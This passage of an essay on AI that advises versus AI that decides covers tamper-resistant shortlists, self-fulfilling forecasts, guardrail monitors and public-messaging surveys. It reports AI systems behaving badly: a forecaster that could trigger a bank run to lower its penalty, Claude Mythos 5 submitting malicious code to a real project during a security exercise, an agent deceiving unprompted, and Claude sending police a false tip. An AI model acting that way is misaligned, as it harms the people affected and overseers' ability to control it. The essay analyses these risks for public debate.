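De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, of the bank Santander's AI laboratory, propose having components separate from the agent draw up the shortlist. One produces the options, and another narrows them down under fixed rules with some randomness. The system commits to the random numbers in advance and reveals them only afterwards, so the agent cannot predict them and plan around them. Other components check the explanations and visibly stop the process if something fails. In tests on financial decisions, including deliberate attempts to game the system, this prevented the agent from guaranteeing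 a particular result, but some options still appeared more often than others.

That limitation is hard to avoid. If the system drew three of the ten plans at random, the manager's favourite would be on the list only 30% of the time. Favouring better plans in the draw makes the list more useful, but it returns some influence to whoever scores the plans. Whoever designs the components that produce and narrow the options also gains part of the power to select.

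An easier safeguard is for the manager to write down a few options before she sees the system's list, or to get a second list from a different supplier. Either could reveal an omission, though two systems trained on similar data may leave out the same plan. Neither helps much when the manager must make hundreds of decisions a day.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also influence events without recommending anything. Gwern points out that when thousands of drivers follow directions from Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, they change the traffic that the software is predicting and can make it worse for everyone. Although each driver can reject the advice, none of them decides where the traffic as a whole will go.

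Bank runs show the problem most clearly. A bank can fail because depositors expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. Suppose a regulator publishes an AI system's estimate of the risk. Depositors ignore any figure up to 20%, and the risk then stays at 5%. If the figure is 60% or more, so many withdraw their money that the risk becomes 90%. Between those points the risk rises in a straight line. (The numbers are invented.)

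| Published risk of a run | Actual risk after publication |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 47.5% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% |

If f(p) is the actual risk after someone publishes the figure p, a forecast is accurate when

f(p) = p

Forecasts of 5%, 33.3% and 90% all meet this condition, so accuracy gives no reason to publish one rather than another. But the choice between 5% and 90% largely determines whether the bank survives, so a system that reports only "90%" has made that decision itself. The regulator can refuse to publish the figure, but she has not been told that 5% would have been just as accurate. If the bank fails, the system will seem to have been right.

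Rewarding accuracy can make this worse. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The average penalty for an accurate forecast of p is then p(1 − p). The 5% forecast would have a penalty of 0.0475 and the 90% forecast 0.09, so a system minimising its penalty would choose the calm outcome. But if panic made a run 99% certain, an accurate forecast of 99% would have a penalty of only 0.0099. The same system would then cause the run, because it would favour whichever outcome was easier to predict. A reader raised this worry about oracles in a 2012 comment on Karnofsky's post.

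Scientist AI removes that incentive because its training doesn't depend on the effects of publishing a forecast. But its users still need a way to choose among several accurate forecasts, and the proposed remedies all have limits.

The first, which Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025, is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Developers could train a system to do this by scoring it only when nobody can read its answer, so that the answer cannot influence its own accuracy by affecting the result. But the forecast then describes a world in which it was never published. If rumours had already raised the bank's risk to 40%, publishing that figure would raise the risk to 47.5%.

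In the 2026 design, the code around the Predictor chooses among accurate forecasts by explicit criteria that people have audited. This is an improvement because outsiders can read the criteria and object to them. The approach works well for the bank, because almost everyone prefers 5%, but less well for house prices, where a forecast that pushes prices up helps owners and hurts buyers. The people who write the criteria would be deciding which group to favor, and the system would apply their decision without anyone approving each forecast.

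Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Suppose any forecast above 50% prompts a government rescue that cuts the bank's risk of failure to 10%, while a forecast of 50% or less leaves the risk at 70%. Bengio and colleagues say the code could then pick the forecast closest to being accurate. That would be 50%, which is wrong by 20 points and leaves the bank in danger. A forecast of 51% would be wrong by 41 points but would probably save the bank. The guardrail might catch such a case, but only if someone had listed bank failures among the harms to check for.

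The system could also withhold its forecast, as the 2026 design allows. This may be the right choice close to an election. But if depositors learn that the system withholds forecasts when a bank is in trouble, a missing forecast could start a run.

The remedy closest to the original idea of an adviser is to give the regulator the whole table. She could see that publishing 5% leads to 5% and publishing 90% leads to 90%, then choose between them and take responsibility for her choice. This would work only if the system predicted depositors' reactions well and the regulator knew to ask for the table.

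### Whether advice can compete

In 2012, Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also skip the work of making an agent safe, so the answer was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues agreed that competition between companies and countries favours agents, and argued that only global coordination could solve the problem. They hoped that a safer kind of AI with many of the same benefits would make an agreement easier to reach.

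So far, companies have mostly chosen agents. They are building them because users want them and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. The supplement adds that engineers cannot keep an AI a docile tool just by wanting to, because training models to be effective tends to make them more driven. Programmers have also tended to stop approving each step as they get used to their agents.

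AI advisers have lasted longer where rules require a person's approval, as they do for American military targets and, for now, prescription renewals in Utah. These rules can hold back competition, but they do not ensure that the person checks carefully.

Organizations without rivals can also face pressure to delegate decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency had no competitors but still automated its fraud findings, and claimants suffered most of the harm from its errors. By contrast, a programmer who lets an agent run unsupervised will often have to repair the damage himself, which gives him some reason to be careful. Systems are therefore probably least likely to remain advice-only where one party saves money by delegating and someone else bears the harm from mistakes. Making the delegating party pay for those mistakes would help keep the systems advisory, as would a legal requirement for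 human approval.

A guardrail has better commercial prospects than an AI that only advises, because it can run beside agents instead of replacing them, as long as it is cheap and fast enough. Anthropic's programming agent already works roughly this way, with a second program screening its commands in place of a person. Bengio and his co-authors propose a much stronger check, which would have no goals of its own and would give calibrated probabilities of harm. But Anthropic's version shows that companies will accept an automatic check when it removes a delay. The agent keeps its authority, and nobody approves the commands that the second program lets through.

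## Explaining the risk to the public

Bengio's proposal takes a long paper to explain, but people who campaign on AI or report on it often have only a sentence or two. One message they use is that the danger is AI replacing decision-makers instead of advising them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, looked at a list of 3,611 active or planned federal uses of AI and saw "a transfer of decision processes from human to machine". The figure counts every listed use, so it does not show how many involve decisions. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office warns that "automated systems, not human managers" sometimes drive decisions about hiring and firing.

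### The case for the message

People can understand the risk of letting software decide without knowing whether a failure came from bias, a coding error or an unintended objective. Suppose a city lets software decide which tenants lose their housing benefit. The software might treat one neighbourhood more harshly, misread a date, or learn to pick tenants who are unlikely to appeal. In each case, a tenant can understand that nobody looked at her file before the money stopped.

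Michigan's fraud program ruined people's finances by following rules that officials had approved. Most people can easily imagine a computer doing that, so they can understand the risk without believing in a malicious machine.

The message also gives voters a question to ask, such as "Does a person look at my case before my benefits stop?" The answer is yes or no, and a journalist can check it. Few voters could do much with an answer about how a developer trained its model.

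### The case against it

AI systems that only advise can do much of the same damage as those that decide. In the hiring experiment, people chose the candidates themselves, but their choices still matched moderately biased recommendations. A company that hires this way could truthfully tell a voter that people decide whom to interview, but that answer would leave out the AI's influence.

Green criticized laws that require human oversight because they let officials offer a signature as proof that a system is safe. The same criticism applies to slogans that call for human oversight. If a campaign wins a rule that a person must sign every decision, that person may end up signing several hundred a day, too many to review carefully.

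Third, the message may understate loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to correct or stop an AI system. "Replacing decision-makers" describes people handing over authority, but nobody authorized Claude Mythos 5 to submit malicious code to a real software project during the British security exercise. A voter who had heard only about replaced officials would not expect that kind of failure.

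The message can also be wrong about which arrangement is safer. If reviewers overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones, removing the reviewers reduces errors, but anyone who took the message literally would oppose that change.

### What people think about advising and deciding

Several surveys have asked separately about AI that advises and AI that decides. The most detailed comes from Switzerland. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. They asked about the best way to make seven kinds of decision: spotting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a course of therapy and releasing prisoners. The averages across all seven were:

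| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a person always checks and steps in if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The rest said they did not know. An AI adviser was the most popular choice both times, and very few people wanted AI to decide alone. But about a quarter were content for AI to decide as long as a person checked, and the question did not specify whether the check came before or after the decision took effect. The largest change was a rise in support for using no AI. Support for an AI adviser fell slightly, so growing distrust of AI did not increase support for limiting it to advice.

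Americans seem warier. Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, while 34% would let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole. Between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part in these decisions. The message that AI should advise and not decide is therefore more permissive than the view of about half the public. A campaign that presents advice as the safe alternative could make some of these people more accepting of AI.

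The wording of the question matters a good deal. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* (2026) reports that 25% of Americans would definitely or probably let AI decide on their mortgage or loan without human oversight, far more than in the Rutgers survey. One possible reason is that the Rutgers survey also let people choose an assistant, and many who would tolerate a system that decides may prefer one that advises when given the choice. The samples and answer scales also differed.

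An experiment in Germany tested the distinction more directly. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, Starke and Lünich compared in 2020 how citizens saw human and AI decision-makers in public administration. People considered AI less legitimate overall, but more legitimate when it supported officials than when it replaced them. They consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions.

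Support for human control is strongest in war. On 25 February 2026, Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found that 79% of 1,976 American adults, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, wanted a human to always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Three days later, a missile hit the school in Minab and killed children. People had approved the target, so the human control that most respondents wanted was already in place and did not prevent the deaths.

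Personal experience with AI may do little to change people's opinions about its use in government. In an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned some to a human manager and others to an algorithmic "AI boss". King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that having an AI boss hardly affected people's views on using AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology could shift them significantly. Campaigners therefore can't assume that people will learn the difference between AI that advises and AI that decides by dealing with both.

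### Tests of other messages

People may agree with a message without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages about AI would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (such as human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

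On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a given message about three times on average. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, forces people to choose between messages, whereas people rating them one at a time may give them all high marks.

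Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came next, followed by the three weaker themes, with existential risk last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages but cannot show how many people each would mobilise. If an extinction message would persuade 20 people in 1,000 to sign a petition, a jobs message would rank above it whether it persuaded 30 or 300. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

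Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real" pulled down the mental health average. Without it, that theme would have scored around zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written warnings about extinction might have scored higher too.

The four researchers are not neutral, because they want the public to demand regulation. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advocates policies on new technology. Their position doesn't make the results wrong, but they acknowledge that their psychological explanation for the weakness of extinction messages is an untested inference.

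An independent survey partly supports the ranking. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 58% of American adults expect AI to affect jobs negatively over the next ten years and 61% expect it to harm children's safety online. But a larger share, 69%, expect harm to personal privacy and data security, a theme that Trippenbach and colleagues did not test.

Their test did not include the message about replaced decision-makers either, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. The closest evidence in the paper is about "World Guardians", its name for affluent, politically active people who worry about society as a whole. In the Seismic Foundation's earlier survey of five countries, 57% of them worried about AI decision-making in warfare and 54% in politics. This suggests that the message has an audience, but doesn't show that it would work on them.

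Researchers could fairly easily test the message that AI should advise and not decide. They could randomly assign people to read either that message or a warning about jobs, and then ask them to sign a real petition. If 30% signed after one message and 35% after the other, a study would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also describe an official who signs 300 AI recommendations a day and ask whether that arrangement is safe. If readers of the first message were more likely to say yes, the message would be leading them to believe that a human signature is enough to make a decision safe.

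### Whether to talk about extinction

Gabriel Alfour, of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks campaigners should tell the public and politicians plainly that AI could cause human extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026), he argues that persuasion is the easiest part of the work because people care about staying alive. In his experience, most lawmakers have never heard of the risk. Experts told ControlAI that politicians would not listen, but it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 supported its campaign.

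A reader commented on the post that, by his count, only 35 of the 112 were members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. He pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots to children and vulnerable adults, and he doubted that any MP treated an AI takeover as a top priority. Alfour replied that the campaign had also led to two debates in the House of Lords. He said his point was that the experts had been wrong to call the subject unmentionable.

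The signatures support that narrower point, and they don't contradict the message test. A lawmaker in a briefing can hear a full argument and ask questions, while a survey respondent sees only one line, so extinction could be a good subject for a meeting even if it is a poor one for a slogan.

Alfour's other argument is that, whichever message works best, it is dishonest for people who work on AI policy because they fear extinction not to make that clear. On this view, a campaigner can honestly warn about AI replacing human decision-makers if she is worried about decisions on benefits and bail. But if she mainly fears extinction and picks the milder message because it polls better, she is hiding her reasons. That seems right, though she could use both messages and explain how they are connected.

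Trippenbach and colleagues would start from everyday harms and build towards rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that the effort could stall at something superficial, like parental controls for chatbots. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a similar concern from the commentator Anton Leicht, who fears that a popular movement would take up everyone's complaints and drop the issue of extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the people who organise will shape the result. Leicht's concern applies strongly to the message about decision-makers. A law requiring a caseworker to approve every benefit cut would help claimants, but it would not affect how a developer trains or tests its most capable model.

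Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Reading about catastrophic risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which still worried them more than catastrophic risks did.

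In one of the three studies, reading about catastrophe may have distracted participants from immediate harms. They rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale afterwards, but the drop just missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The next study was larger and found no drop. These experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they don't show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

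A concrete example may help even when the subject is catastrophe. The research firm Engagious (2026) found that it had to describe a real case of harm before catastrophic risks from AI seemed plausible to people. It had expected to be able to move straight to those risks from people's current concerns about AI. When its researchers introduced a story about Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, respondents brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The researchers had acknowledged in their script that the risk sounded like science fiction, which may have prompted some of these comparisons.

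### Words that shift responsibility

After AISI reported the exercise in which agents attacked real targets, some people said AI models were "going rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, objects that this language is convenient for AI companies, because human responsibility seems to disappear if the public thinks agents act on their own. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of Anthropic's incidents that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

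Seth's description goes too far the other way. Nobody had told Anthropic's models to attack real systems, and AISI said the agent in its own exercise turned to deception "without specific prompting". "Going rogue" leaves out the people who gave the agent internet access, and "doing what it was told" leaves out what its training made it willing to do. It is clearer to say that AISI gave Anthropic's model internet access for a test and the model then submitted malicious code to a real project.

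The word "decide" causes similar trouble. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws use it only for people and institutions, and describe software as scoring, ranking or classifying. By that standard, the message about replaced decision-makers is badly worded, because "AI is replacing officials" leaves out whoever chose to replace them.

But naming only the institution can also hide the lack of human review. "The agency decided that Bauserman had committed fraud" sounds as if somebody had considered his case. It is clearer to write "The agency let its software find people guilty without anyone reading their files," because this wording holds the agency responsible and includes the fact that nobody checked.

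The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, found that the public tends to think of AI and humans as opponents (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). This makes it hard to see the people who design, run and interpret AI systems, so AI looks more independent than it is. The phrase "AI is replacing decision-makers" encourages this way of thinking. In survey experiments, describing what people do at each stage made participants less likely to believe that AI works without humans. The institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) reports a total of 8,255 participants across all its research.

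FrameWorks Institute also makes a riskier recommendation, which is to tell people that AI is not aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure participants who had feared that AI might take over. The institute welcomes the change because it wants people to think about social justice instead of "dystopian concerns". But for a campaigner worried about loss of control, the reassurance would be false, because a system can do harm without being conscious. Claude did not need awareness to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, and an agent does not need it to pursue an unintended objective.

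Most Americans probably do not need much persuading that AI can be biased. In a YouGov survey (2026), 32% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make unbiased decisions, while 56% had little or none. The institute also believes that the public sees AI as objective and less biased than people. The survey suggests otherwise, although the institute distinguishes mindsets from opinions, and people may hold a deep assumption that contradicts what they tell a pollster.

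After the Minab strike, some people blamed AI and others blamed humans alone. People suspected AI early, and within weeks members of Congress were asking whether Maven had picked the school. O'Connor's headline said AI had "betrayed" Trump's war, which makes the people running the war sound like victims of their software. Blaming AI before anyone had evidence drew attention away from the people who had left the database out of date and the commanders who bypassed its warnings. Albergotti's headline blamed "Humans — not AI", which treats the two as alternatives, but people can be fully responsible for a strike even if the software they chose helped create the rush.

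### One sentence and two cases

A better sentence might be: "The risk is that a computer's answer takes effect before anyone who can say no has checked it." This covers advice as well as decisions, and it makes clear that approving an answer without checking it is not enough. It uses "computer" rather than "AI" because the people Michigan accused would not have cared whether its program counted as AI.

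The sentence fits Michigan well because the program's findings took effect automatically, and anyone who had read Bauserman's pay slip could have stopped the case against him. It fits less well where employees handled the case. Some of them could have rejected the program's finding but saw no reason to, because they averaged wages the same way it did. The sentence holds for their cases only if "checked" means comparing the answer with something other than the computer's own figures, such as the weekly pay records.

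The original message fails in the harder case of the humanities grants, because ChatGPT did not replace anyone and the government could insist that the acting chairman made the final decision. The new sentence works better, because a reporter who started from it would ask who could have stopped the cancellations and what that person had read. McDonald checked some of ChatGPT's answers and objected, but he had no power to stop the cancellations. Fox had that power but could not name a grant he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. These facts would have exposed the problem, though not all of it, because Fox and Cavanaugh were carrying out a policy that would have been unlawful however carefully they had checked.
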